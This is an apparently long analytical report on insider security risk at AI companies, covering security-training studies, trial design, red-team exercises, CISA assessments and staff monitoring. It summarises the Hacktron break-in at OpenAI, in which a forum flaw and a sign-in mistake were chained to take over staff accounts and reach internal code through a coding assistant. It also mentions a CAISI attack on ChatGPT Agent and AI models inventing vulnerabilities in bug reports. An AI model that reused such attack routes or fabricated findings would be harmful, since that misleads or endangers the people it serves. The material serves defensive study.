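Programmers may ignore security simply because nobody mentioned it. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked 20 students to write code that stores users' passwords. They told half the students that the study was about how easy a programming tool was to use, and told the other half to store the passwords securely. Nobody in the first group stored them securely. Some said they would have done so for a real company, but when the researchers later hired freelancers for a similar job, most of the freelancers also needed prompting.

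*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), which reviews these experiments, reports that understanding the security concepts did not always lead to a secure solution. In a follow-up study, years of experience with the programming language had no significant effect on security, but copying and pasting code improved it.

That last result seems to conflict with another study in the same review. Acar and colleagues ran a laboratory study with 54 Android developers, and those who used Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. The most likely explanation for both results is that people copy whatever is nearest, so the result depends on the quality of the example. A company could give data scientists a notebook template that already fetches keys from a safe store. The template might help as much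 as the lesson on keys, without relying on anyone's memory.

Reminders also seem to help people who review other people's code. Larissa Braz and colleagues reported in 2022 that reviewers were much more likely to find a planted flaw if the researchers had told them to focus on security. Giving them a checklist as well did not improve their results significantly. A deployment system could easily show such a reminder to anyone reviewing a prompt or dataset change. However, an experiment with one review per session can't show how quickly people stop reading a reminder they see repeatedly.

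The most direct evidence on warnings comes from an online experiment with 53 participants, which Peter Gorski and colleagues reported in 2018. Some participants saw security advice inside their programming tool when they used a cryptographic function unsafely, and 73% of them fixed their code. This effect is far larger than the one the phishing trials found for lessons. But the two kinds of study differ in almost every way, and volunteers in an experiment have no deadline and good reason to respond to the message.

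On this evidence, a warning is more likely than training to stop a known mistake. It reaches the data scientist while she can still fix the mistake, doesn't depend on her memory, and takes no time from colleagues who aren't making it. In its guide to AI development, NIST similarly says that automated tools should ideally do the vast majority of the work of securing that development.

Software can only warn about what it can recognise, however. It may detect an API key in a commit, but not that a colleague got the key by phone or that a dataset came from an unreliable source. Staff can also dismiss a warning they don't understand. Someone who knows that the repository keeps old versions will probably respond to a blocked upload by cancelling the key, while someone who doesn't may delete the line and try again. Training and software warnings therefore probably work better together, though this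 is a guess that a trial could test.

### How far do results from developers carry over?

Data scientists write code, so some of these results should apply to them. Like developers, they work from examples they find online and have managers who decide how they spend their time. Votipka and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that security experience matters more than general experience. If so, a data scientist with no security background would be roughly comparable to a developer with none.

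The groups with the least security expertise gained most from Weir's workshops, which is encouraging for data scientists. But the workshops relied on participants identifying threats without instruction, and data scientists may not be able to do this. Many of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed knew little about attacks on models, and people who don't know that a model file can run code won't list it as a threat. Weir and colleagues also could not check whether the developers' lists were complete or accurate.

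Developers mostly produce code, which colleagues read and tools test. Data scientists also produce datasets, notebooks and models, which have weaker tests, so their mistakes are more likely to reach users. Effective training would therefore be more valuable for data scientists, and its results are harder to predict from studies of passwords and cryptography.

None of the developer studies measured the effect of training on data scientists, and no randomised trial of security training for data scientists or machine-learning engineers has become a standard reference. An AI company may have run one internally, but companies rarely publish such trials. Claims that role-specific training makes AI teams safer therefore rest on reasoning and on evidence from other occupations.

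### The trial that is missing

Role-specific training should be compared with a general course of the same length to test whether tailoring a course to the job makes it better. If the second group received no training, the effect of the tailored content couldn't be separated from the effect of training in general. *Security Incentivization* (2026) uses this kind of comparison in a controlled experiment on incentive payments. The researchers rewarded eight student teams for reducing security problems and six others for improving general code quality, so both groups had an incentive.

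The main outcome could be the share of staff who commit at least one working secret to a repository in a quarter. Software can count this the same way in both groups without data on who took which course, and can include secrets in notebook output and old versions of files. The researchers should choose the outcome before they begin so that they aren't tempted to report whichever measure improved.

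Suppose that 10% of staff with general training commit a secret each quarter, and role-specific training would cut this to 7%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there. These choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350.

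The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The last is the difference the trial is designed to detect, and because the formula squares it, halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Staff who commit a secret each quarter, general course | Role-specific course | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 21% | 360 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
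| 10% | 7% | 1,350 |
| 10% | 8.3% | 4,500 |
| 2% | 1.4% | 7,270 |

The 10% leak rate is an assumption. If leaks are rarer, as in the last row, a trial needs far more people to detect the same 30% reduction. The fourth row uses a drop of 1.7 percentage points, the same as training achieved in the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health, which may be more realistic than 3 points.

Few AI teams are large enough to run this comparison alone. Suppose the role-specific course cut the share of people who commit a secret from 10% to 7%. A team of 100, split in half, would expect five people with the general course and three or four with the role-specific one to commit a secret, and would have about an 8% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the new course worked perfectly, so that five people in one group committed a secret and nobody in the other did, the result would narrowly miss the usual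 standard of significance (p ≈ 0.056 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers). A company that ran this trial and saw no significant difference would learn almost nothing about the course.

Colleagues also learn from one another. If one data scientist takes the new course and shows the person beside her how to cancel a key, the difference between the groups shrinks. Assigning whole teams avoids most of this but requires more people, because teammates share habits and so provide less independent information. With teams of 10 and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the number required rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 1,960 people, or 196 teams, in each group. The payments experiment had the same problem on a smaller scale, since its 84 students formed only 14 teams.

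Several designs would make the trial more practical:

- Pooling. Several companies run the same two courses and count leaks in the same way, and a university combines the results. The companies need to share only totals, which should make their lawyers less nervous.
- Measuring for longer. Four quarters of data from each person tell researchers more than one. If the correlation between a person's results in different quarters is 0.3, the requirement falls from 1,350 to about 640 in each group, before allowing for teams. The saving would be smaller if the effect of the course faded during the year.
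- A staggered start. Every team eventually gets the new course, but chance decides whether it starts in January, April, July or October. Managers are more likely to accept this than permanently withholding a course they believe in. The researchers then have to allow for changes during the year, such as a new scanner or a large project.
- Testing the course and a warning together. Researchers assign each person at random to the new course, a new warning, both or neither. If the two don't affect each other's success, the same 2,700 people can answer both questions, with about 675 in each of the four groups. Finding out whether the warning works better for people who took the course would take many more.

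A code-hosting service could test warnings on a scale that no AI company can match. It could show different messages to randomly chosen developers whose uploads it blocks for containing a key, and see who cancels the key and who only deletes the line. It could also look separately at people who upload notebooks, a rough proxy for data scientists. The service could test a two-minute lesson this way, though not easily a two-hour course.

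A trial could also use fewer people if it measured a more common event. Blocked uploads are the obvious choice because most companies with a scanner already log them. But trained staff might learn to avoid the scanner by sending keys through chat, and the trial would record that as an improvement. The researchers would need to count secrets in chat as well, at least in a sample of channels that staff know about. They should also record how quickly people cancel leaked keys and how often they report their own mistakes. If the course works, reports may go up at first, so a company that treats every report as a failure would reject the better course.

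## What do internal adversarial exercises show?

An internal adversarial exercise is an authorised test in which people play an attacker, or a careless or hostile insider, against their own organisation. It measures what staff and systems do, which a quiz after a training course can't. A good exercise can prove that people can use a shortcut and measure how long colleagues take to notice. It gives much weaker evidence that a company is safe, and nobody has shown convincingly that holding exercises makes staff more careful.

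### Kinds of exercise

| Exercise | What happens | What it can show about insider risk | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop exercise | Staff talk through an invented incident without touching live systems | Whether anybody knows who may cancel a key or switch off a model at night | Whether they would do it, and how fast |
| Penetration test | Specialists look for ways into named systems during an agreed period | Flaws and excess permissions in those systems | How staff react, if they know about the test |
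| Exercise from an insider's access | Testers start with an ordinary employee's login or laptop | What one careless, deceived or hostile insider could reach | How easily an outsider could get that far |
| Joint attacker-defender exercise | Testers repeat each step while the defenders watch for it | Which actions leave no trace in the logs | Whether the defenders would have noticed unprompted |
| Bug bounty | The company pays outsiders who report flaws under published rules | Flaws that its own staff missed | Anything the rules exclude |

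Security specialists often call a test that starts from an insider's access an "assumed breach" exercise. This is probably the most useful kind of test for insider risk, because a team that spends two weeks looking for a way in may have no time left to check what a data scientist's normal login can reach.

AI companies also use the term "red teaming" for trying to make a model misbehave. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* describes testers who do this. OpenAI pays for reports of AI abuse and safety problems separately from reports of security flaws, and SecurityWeek puts the bounty for the former at up to $7,500. A model could pass every test of its answers even if 12 people on the team that built it share one key.

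OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker control that computer, and its full attack worked about half the time. This was a useful test of the product, but it didn't measure how OpenAI's employees handle keys or reviews.

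Microsoft's and Google's accounts of their AI red teams cover both models and ordinary security. In 2025, Microsoft's team published lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. One case study involved an outdated component in a video-processing application, a familiar security flaw that had little to do with the model's answers. Daniel Fabian, the head of Google's red teams, wrote in 2023 that Google's testers imitate attackers ranging from foreign governments to malicious insiders, and that ordinary measures such as locking down systems and models reduce much of the risk. Neither account reports how often simulated insiders succeeded or colleagues noticed them, so outsiders can learn from the examples but can't judge how well either company would handle an insider attack.

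### One exercise, from permission to retest

In one week, the company behind the customer-support assistant could test how it would handle a data scientist leaving, a team key leaking, and somebody changing the live prompt without a review.

1. Authorisation. The executive responsible for the systems signs a document naming the testers, the dates and the systems they may touch. If a vendor runs one of those systems, the vendor has to agree too.
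2. Limits. The testers use no real customer data, change nothing that customers can see and stay out of employees' personal accounts. A few people know about the exercise and can stop it with one phone call. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) notes that the safeguards for hired testers depend on each contract, so the company should write its own list before it signs.
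3. Scenario. A volunteer plays the departing data scientist, and his manager enters a pretend leaving date in the staff records. On another day, a tester posing as a member of the public warns the company that a team key has leaked. On a third, a product engineer who is in on the exercise tries to save an unreviewed line to a copy of the assistant that serves only test accounts.
4. Decoys. The "leaked" key is a decoy credential, which looks real but opens nothing and sends an alert when anyone uses it. The testers plant a few more in places where staff leave real ones, such as an old notebook and a chat channel.
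5. Measures. An observer records when each event began, when somebody first noticed it, when that person told the security team, and when the company cancelled the credential or undid the change.
6. Debrief. Within a few days, the testers and staff go through the timeline together. They discuss what people could see at each point and don't name anyone who made a mistake.
7. Repair. Each gap gets one owner and a date. The testers remove their decoys, accounts and tools, and somebody else checks that they have.
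8. Retest. The testers repeat the events later without announcing the date, and vary them slightly in case the team fixed only the one key they used.

The results might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Event | First run | Retest two months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data scientist leaves | His main login closed in 1 hour, but one API key still worked when the test ended on day 5 | Every credential cancelled in 3 hours |
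| Team key leaks | Somebody noticed after 50 minutes, reported it after 2 hours and cancelled the key after 26 hours | Noticed after 45 minutes, reported after 1 hour, cancelled after 2 hours |
| Unreviewed prompt change | The settings page accepted it, and a colleague noticed after 2 days | The settings page refused it |

Recording separate times for noticing, reporting and cancelling a leaked key helps a company decide what to fix. In the first run, better training on reporting leaks could have saved two hours at most, because 24 of the 26 hours passed after the security team knew about the key. That delay came from finding every program that used the key. The company could shorten the search by giving each person and program a separate key.

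The company should record that the leaver's API key kept working for "more than five days" rather than five, because it still worked when the testers stopped. After one repeat of the exercise, the five-minute improvement in the time taken to notice the leak is too small to be meaningful.

### What CISA's testers found

The US cybersecurity agency CISA tests organisations' defences on request and occasionally publishes the results. The testers play outside attackers, but once inside they usually use valid accounts, so the findings also apply to insiders.

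OODA Loop's *CISA releases red team assessment on critical infrastructure* describes a CISA exercise in which the testers first try to stay hidden, then try to provoke a response. This shows how obvious an intruder has to be before somebody acts. In another exercise, CISA measures how long its team can remain on the network, then works with the defenders on what they missed.

| Published | Organisation | How far the testers got | What the defenders did |
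| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Large infrastructure operator with many sites | Lasting access to the network, close to sensitive systems | Noticed nothing, even when the testers tried to provoke them |
| July 2024 | Federal agency | Inside the agency and on to an outside partner | Noticed nothing for five months |
| November 2024 | Infrastructure operator | Sensitive business systems | Found early signs but acted too slowly |
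| August 2026 | Government organisation | Control of the Windows network, sensitive systems and cloud services | Received alerts and did not respond |
| August 2026 | Water utility | The same, after trusted staff gave the testers a machine | Isolated the first three machines within 20 minutes |

A large security budget didn't guarantee detection at the first organisation, which CISA (2023) described as having a mature security posture. *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening* (2023), the American Hospital Association's copy of the advisory, reports that an extra login check kept the testers out of one sensitive system there. The testers ran out of time to finish a plan for reaching a second, but a real attacker would not have had that deadline.

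CISA (2024) blamed the federal agency's weak controls, poor log handling, decentralised teams and habit of looking only for known attack methods. That habit would make it easy to miss unusual activity from a valid employee's login.

The two tests published in August 2026 are the most informative because CISA ran them at the same time. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the testers got into the security team's email at the government organisation and watched low- and medium-severity alerts about their own activity go unanswered. Thousands of false alarms, some marked as more serious, had buried the real alerts. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that one organisation learned of the break-in only when CISA told it.

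At the water utility, three employees clicked a malicious link, and the security team isolated their machines in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The response mattered more than the clicks. But 20 minutes is long enough to copy about 150 gigabytes at one gigabit per second.

After the defenders shut them out, the testers switched to an assumed-breach exercise, in which staff who knew about the test gave them a machine with the access they would have had if nobody had noticed the first attack. From there the testers reached sensitive business systems and cloud services before the defenders caught them again. The headline that CISA "fully compromised" both organisations is therefore a little unfair to the utility, which had stopped the first attempt within minutes. The second exercise is the worrying one for insider risk, because it showed that somebody with ordinary inside access could still get a long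 way.

Several findings match the ways AI teams leak credentials. At the government organisation, testers found readable passwords on an administrator's workstation, as well as Amazon cloud keys with no expiry date, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). Neither organisation had a process for cancelling stolen session tokens, so resetting the employee's password alone might not have shut the intruder out.

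Neither organisation used access rules to restrict its service accounts, for example by refusing logins from unexpected places. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) reports that CISA's testers have never seen an organisation use Microsoft's version of these rules during an assessment. This matters to AI teams because service accounts often have access to training data and model weights.

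In *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, Bennet (2026) lists three lessons from the two 2026 tests: tuning alerts against a baseline of normal activity, reducing friction between teams and using controls designed for the cloud. The first two resemble the lessons from the federal agency two years earlier. Security teams apparently struggled more with too many alerts and unclear responsibility for acting on them than with a lack of tools.

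The testers got inside all five organisations. These weren't a random sample, because the organisations asked for a test and CISA chose which results to publish. If they had been, the true success rate would very probably be at least 55%, since at any lower rate five successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). None of the five was an AI company. Findings may recur partly because the same agency tends to look for the same things each time.

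### Does talking through an incident help?

A tabletop exercise takes little staff time. Eight people spending two hours on the leaked-key scenario would use 16 hours. They might discover that only one engineer knows how to cancel the key and that she is on holiday, a problem they could fix without a live test.

There is little evidence that tabletop exercises improve the response to a later real incident. IBM's 2022 report on the cost of data breaches found that breaches cost companies with an incident-response team and a tested plan $2.66 million less on average than companies with neither. That is a correlation, and companies that rehearse probably also have more staff and better tools. The figure also combines having a team with testing its plan, so it can't isolate the effect of a tabletop exercise.

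Research on emergency exercises in health care has a similar gap. A 2017 review led by Elena Skryabina found mostly self-reported benefits, in participants' knowledge and confidence. Participants may well feel better prepared after a good discussion, but the trials of phishing training show that a change in knowledge can have little effect on behaviour.

A company could measure the effect of the tabletop exercise by running it with a randomly chosen half of its teams, then giving every team an unannounced decoy-key drill a month later. If the teams that did the exercise cancelled the key much faster, the exercise probably helped. Most companies have too few teams to detect a small benefit, but they might detect a large one, such as cancelling the key in two hours instead of a day.

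### Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI

Two AI-company cases in 2026 came from outside researchers rather than an internal exercise. Outsiders choose their own target and may not know the company's plans, so their work can expose assumptions that an internal team shares with its colleagues. But the company has less control over what they access, and the public often hears the researchers' version first.

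rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, give Hacktron AI's account of its July break-in. The researchers combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system. That let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of several employees who used the forum. Some staff had connected their accounts to GitHub, so the researchers could reach internal code. They say the whole process took less than 72 hours.

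To prove it without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's coding assistant to submit a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's main internal repository. Hacktron did not claim that the change could have passed OpenAI's code review, so the case provides little evidence about whether an intruder could have altered a live product this way.

According to its timeline, Hacktron reported the problem on the morning of 25 July and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later, which was fast, especially on a Saturday. The timeline mentions no earlier alarm at OpenAI, but Hacktron wouldn't necessarily have known about one. The timeline is therefore a fair measure of how quickly OpenAI repaired the flaw, but only weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would have noticed it on its own.

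The employees don't seem to have been careless. They logged in to their own company's forum and connected a company product to a code service. More training probably would not have prevented the break-in, but narrower permissions for each connection would have reduced what the researchers could reach.

OpenAI said its $6,500 award covered only the weakness on its own side, because its bounty rules explicitly excluded testing the forum. On its security page, OpenAI invites hackers "acting in good faith" to report flaws, and this case shows a limit of such invitations. The company had a decent reason for the exclusion, since another firm hosts the forum. But attackers don't follow bounty rules, and an authorised tester who did would have left the forum alone and might never have found the route.

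### Cathedral, Anthropic and OpenAI's next sprint

KultureGeek reports in *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* that Cathedral Systems broke into Anthropic's systems under a programme for finding flaws, and reached business, human-resources and IT systems through third-party software. Cathedral's founders include former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency.

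Cathedral and Anthropic describe the seriousness of the intrusion differently. In the Reuters report carried by NDTV, Cathedral claimed access to sensitive Slack discussions, while Anthropic mentioned contacts and account records. Anthropic also said, according to KultureGeek, that the intrusion had not compromised Claude conversations, source code or model weights. Both accounts could be true, because staff can discuss a model in detail without posting its code, but outsiders can't tell how much the messages revealed.

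| | Hacktron and OpenAI, July | Cathedral and Anthropic, October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides accept | A real flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system, which OpenAI fixed and paid for | Cathedral reached some internal data |
| Only the tester's claim | The number of staff accounts within reach, and possible access to email and Slack | Access to Slack channels with sensitive model details |
| Only the company's claim | That it has reduced the risk of similar attacks | That code, weights and Claude conversations were safe |

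Both cases involved third parties, as did the one in which outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. CISA's testers also moved from the federal agency into an outside partner's systems. An exercise that stops at the company's own network can therefore miss some of the most likely attack routes, but including vendors requires their permission, and some will refuse.

On 2 November, OpenAI announced its next internal security sprint, a short period when staff focus on finding and fixing weaknesses. Cathedral's researchers will join OpenAI's teams and use the company's models to test its defences. Zhang writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that Hacktron will also work with OpenAI, mainly on connections with outside services. That focus makes sense after July. Both firms have gained a valuable customer after publicising break-ins, which gives other security start-ups a reason to make their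 findings sound dramatic.

OpenAI had already run at least one sprint. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that the company asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time for security. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes a recent sprint with more than 250 people, which may be the same one. The November announcement is a plan, so it provides no evidence yet of what Cathedral will find or how much OpenAI will fix.

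OpenAI's higher bounties are a smaller change than the headlines suggest. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) puts the new maximum at nearly $172,000, but that includes bonuses, according to the OpenAI post that Mediafax reprinted. KultureGeek gives the maximum before bonuses as $100,000, the same figure OpenAI announced in March 2025, when it raised the maximum from $20,000 (OpenAI, *Security on the path to AGI*). The increase matters more for ordinary critical findings, whose rewards have more than quadrupled. This is probably the better place to spend the money, because few researchers ever win the top prize.

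### Finding a gap and closing it

CISA's testers promptly told their contacts at the federal agency about the unpatched device they had used to get in, but the agency took over two weeks to install an available patch, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. OpenAI took 14 hours to make its repair after the Hacktron report. The repairs may have differed in difficulty, but an organisation that has asked for a test should be ready to act on the result.

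Many findings go unfixed for much longer. The testing company Cobalt reported in 2025 that its customers had fixed 48% of all the flaws its testers found and 69% of the serious ones, but only 21% of the serious flaws in generative AI applications. Cobalt has an interest in selling more tests, but a low repair rate is unlikely to help it do so. AI flaws may be harder to fix, because a company can't always patch a model's behaviour the way it patches a program.

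A ticket marked "done" is also weak proof of a repair, because only a retest shows whether the gap has closed. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* charts how many urgent and high-priority findings the company's staff completed each week, but warns that a recorded completion doesn't prove that the fix was deployed and independently verified.

Security tests can leave new ways into a system. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an assessment in which, MeriTalk reports, the testers first got in through a hidden control program that an earlier security assessor had left on a server.

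Finding flaws has also become much easier than fixing them. *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, paused one programme for widely used internet software in March 2026 because AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than volunteers could repair them. Some reports described convincing flaws that AI models had invented, and staff had to spend time ruling them out. OpenAI likewise said in ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone". A company that can repair five gaps a month gains little from a test that finds 50 unless it learns which five matter most.

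### How much do failed attempts prove?

A small exercise can't establish that reviews are reliable, even if reviewers catch every bad edit. Suppose testers submit three bad prompt edits over a few weeks, and the reviewers catch all of them. If each edit had a 63% chance of getting through, reviewers would still catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

The usual way to state this is to find the highest success rate that the result doesn't rule out at the 95% level. If n attempts all fail, that rate p is:

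p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | True success rate could be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

When an exercise finds no failures in 30 or more attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. Most exercises include far fewer than 30 attempts of any one kind, so finding no failures usually doesn't rule out a high failure rate.

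The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally difficult. If one careful reviewer caught all three edits, the company has learned only how well she reviews. Skilled testers also improve as they go. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, then discovered a way to use them. Had the team stopped earlier, it might have counted those attempts as failures.

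A single test can be enough when software enforces the rule. If the settings page blocks an unapproved edit, it will normally block the same edit tomorrow, so the company needs to repeat the test only after changing the page or its permissions. Exercises that depend on a reviewer's attention or a colleague's willingness to report something need many more attempts, because people's behavior varies from day to day.

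The same problem affects a before-and-after comparison. Suppose bad edits got through in all three attempts before a repair and in none of three afterwards. Chance alone would produce a split that extreme about 10% of the time (Fisher's exact test). If all four attempts succeeded before the repair and none of four did afterwards, the figure would be about 3%. Even then, the company couldn't be sure that the repair made the difference, because staff who remember the first exercise may be watching for the second, and there is no untested group to compare them with. Repairing one team's systems some months before another's would provide a rough comparison.

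AI may make more attempts affordable, since 300 automated attempts could cost less than three by a hired specialist. OpenAI already uses its models to search its own systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). But if the same model makes every attempt, it may miss the same gap 300 times, and the table would then make the defenses look stronger than they are. Mixing models and human testers reduces this problem without removing it.

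### When staff feel tricked

Exercises work partly by deceiving colleagues, and some deceptions do more harm than good. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy emailed staff a fake offer of a $650 holiday bonus to test whether they would fall for phishing, and apologised after a public outcry. The test was realistic, since criminals would send such an email, but employees had good reason to resent getting it from their employer during the pandemic.

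Resentment can weaken security directly. An engineer who suspects that a strange message is another test may ignore it, and a colleague who looked foolish in the last debrief may hide a real mistake. Decoy credentials carry a similar risk. A curious data scientist who tries a key she finds in an old notebook will set off an alarm, and a manager may treat her as a thief before anyone asks why she tried it.

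Some precautions take little effort and don't make the test much easier to spot. The company can tell staff every year that it runs exercises, without giving dates, use volunteers to play the insider, and share only team results with managers. It should also rule out certain lures in advance, such as pay, redundancy and family illness. Comparing the number of genuine security reports in the three months before and after an exercise would give an early sign of damaged trust, although a new scanner or a real attack could change that number too.

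## How can a company monitor staff without silencing them?

A company can monitor its most sensitive systems closely without discouraging staff from raising concerns, provided it treats an alert as a reason to check and not as evidence of guilt. Deliberate theft is so rare that most alerts about it will involve innocent people. Staff who fear an investigation may also stop reporting their own mistakes, which probably cause more harm than theft does.

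### From a log entry to an investigation

Insider-risk monitoring mostly uses records that systems produce anyway. The identity service logs who signed in, when and from where. The storage service logs which files each account opened or copied, and the network logs the destinations of large transfers. Some companies also collect the contents of emails and chats, or install software that records laptop screens.

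Monitoring software compares new activity with what is normal for that person or team. Suppose the data scientist who works on the customer-support assistant usually copies two gigabytes a day during office hours, then copies 300 gigabytes at two in the morning. The software raises an alert. A careful company would handle it roughly like this:

1. An analyst looks for a harmless explanation in work records, such as a scheduled training job or a new project. Most alerts should end here.
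2. If there is none, the analyst finds out where the data went. A copy to the team's cluster is ordinary, but a copy to a personal cloud account, like the one Linwei Ding used for Google's files, is not.
3. A small group from security, human resources and the legal department decides whether to look at anything more private, such as messages, and records its reasons.
4. The company preserves the logs, and suspends the account if the danger is urgent.
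5. Somebody talks to the employee. She may have an explanation that nobody considered, or an outsider may have been using her login.
6. The group closes the case or takes it further, and gives the employee its reasons in writing.

Logs miss whatever happens outside the company's systems. In the Alfozan case, colleagues found the hidden recorder.

### One alert in twelve

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are malicious. Its detector flags 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. That sounds accurate, but there are 4,995 honest people to flag by mistake:

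- True alerts: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
- False alerts: 0.01 × 4,995 ≈ 50
- Share of alerts that are right: 4.5 ÷ 54.5 ≈ 8%, or about one in twelve

The detector would also have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of missing at least one of the five malicious people, if it flags each one independently.

All these figures are invented, and nobody knows how many staff at an AI company are malicious. The table changes one assumption at a time.

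| Assumption | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| The detector catches all five | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| Only one person is malicious | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| It looks for a careless act that 500 people commit | 450 | 45 | 91% |

Cutting false alarms helps far more than catching more thieves. The last row matters most for an AI team. A detector of the same quality works far better on common mistakes, such as keys pasted into chat, and the company can respond to nearly all of those alerts by helping someone fix the problem.

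False alarms also add up over time. If the detector runs every month and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 11% of honest staff at least once in a year (1 − 0.99¹²), or roughly 570 people. In practice it would flag fewer people more often, because the same habits trigger it each time. A rule about unusual hours will keep flagging parents who work after bedtime and engineers who talk to colleagues in Asia.

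The analyst's second check can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose that looking at where the data went clears 90% of the honest people who were flagged and keeps 90% of the malicious ones. About four true alerts and five false ones would remain, so nearly half would be correct. This works only if the second check uses different evidence from the first, because a second rule about late-night work would flag the same people again.

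Even after two checks, about five honest employees would remain under suspicion alongside four thieves. A manager who confronts the suspects at that point, or tells their colleagues, may do lasting harm to the honest ones.

### What to log

Detailed logs of a few valuable things are more useful than broad surveillance of everyone, because they produce fewer false alarms. Copying model weights out of storage is rare and has few innocent explanations, so an alert about it is worth reading. Monitoring keystrokes and private messages mostly collects information about honest people and reveals little about theft. At the government organisation that CISA tested, thousands of false alarms had already hidden the real ones.

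The logs are also sensitive because they can show that somebody is ill, looking for another job or talking to a regulator, and the analysts who read them are insiders too. The company can limit the damage by showing analysts only an account number until step 3, deleting most records after a fixed period, and logging every search of the logs. It should also exclude its confidential reporting channel from monitoring, because an anonymous form gives little protection if the network log shows who opened it.

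Monitoring AI agents avoids some of these privacy problems. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. A replay is an easier test than live use because the company knew what to look for and could tolerate false alarms.

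Monitoring staff can reduce misconduct or increase it. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 restaurants that introduced software to detect theft by waiting staff, and reported in 2015 that theft fell and revenue rose. Chase Thiel and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The restaurant study is closer to real work. But skimming from bills is easy to define and much more common than stealing model weights, so an alert for it is more likely to be correct.

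### Does fair treatment reduce the motive?

Some companies try to give staff less reason to cause harm. Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's CERT division argued for this in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016). They examined past incidents and surveyed organisations that share information about insider threats, looking at how engaged people are in their work, how connected they feel to colleagues, and how far they think their organisation supports them. Perceived support had the clearest link with misbehaviour, and organisations that reported more support reported less misbehaviour.

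The survey was small and correlational. An organisation that has suffered a theft may respond with tighter rules that make its staff feel less supported, so the cause could run the other way. The survey also relied on specialists in insider risk, who are poorly placed to judge whether other staff feel well treated.

A 1990 study by Jerald Greenberg gives stronger evidence about motive. A manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15% at two of its plants and left it unchanged at a third. Managers at one of the two plants explained the cut fully and expressed regret, while managers at the other said little. Theft rose at both plants during the cut, but much more where managers said little, and fell when normal pay returned. Three factories are a tiny sample, and stealing tools is very different from copying model designs. Still, theft rose and fell with the pay cut, which a one-time survey can't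 show.

Ordinary support can address specific grievances. ByteDance says the intern it accuses of sabotage was angry about how a project allocated resources. A way to appeal such decisions takes little effort to set up and also helps the honest majority. Fair treatment won't deter someone who joined to steal, so it can't replace controls on the model weights.

### Why people hide their mistakes

A data scientist who publishes a key by accident is usually the first to know. If she reports it at once, the company can cancel the key before most strangers find it. If she expects punishment, she may delete the line containing the key and say nothing.

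Much of the evidence on fear and reporting comes from hospitals and aviation. In 1996, Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units, expecting the better-led ones to make fewer medication errors, but they recorded more. Her explanation was that nurses in units with supportive managers felt able to report errors, while nurses elsewhere kept quiet. Eight units are too few to prove this, but the result gives security chiefs a reason not to treat a low number of reports as success.

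In a larger example, a 2001 Danish law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported incidents, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to the protection alone. Neither example involves leaked keys. Software may find a leaked key anyway, but an early report from the person who leaked it still saves time.

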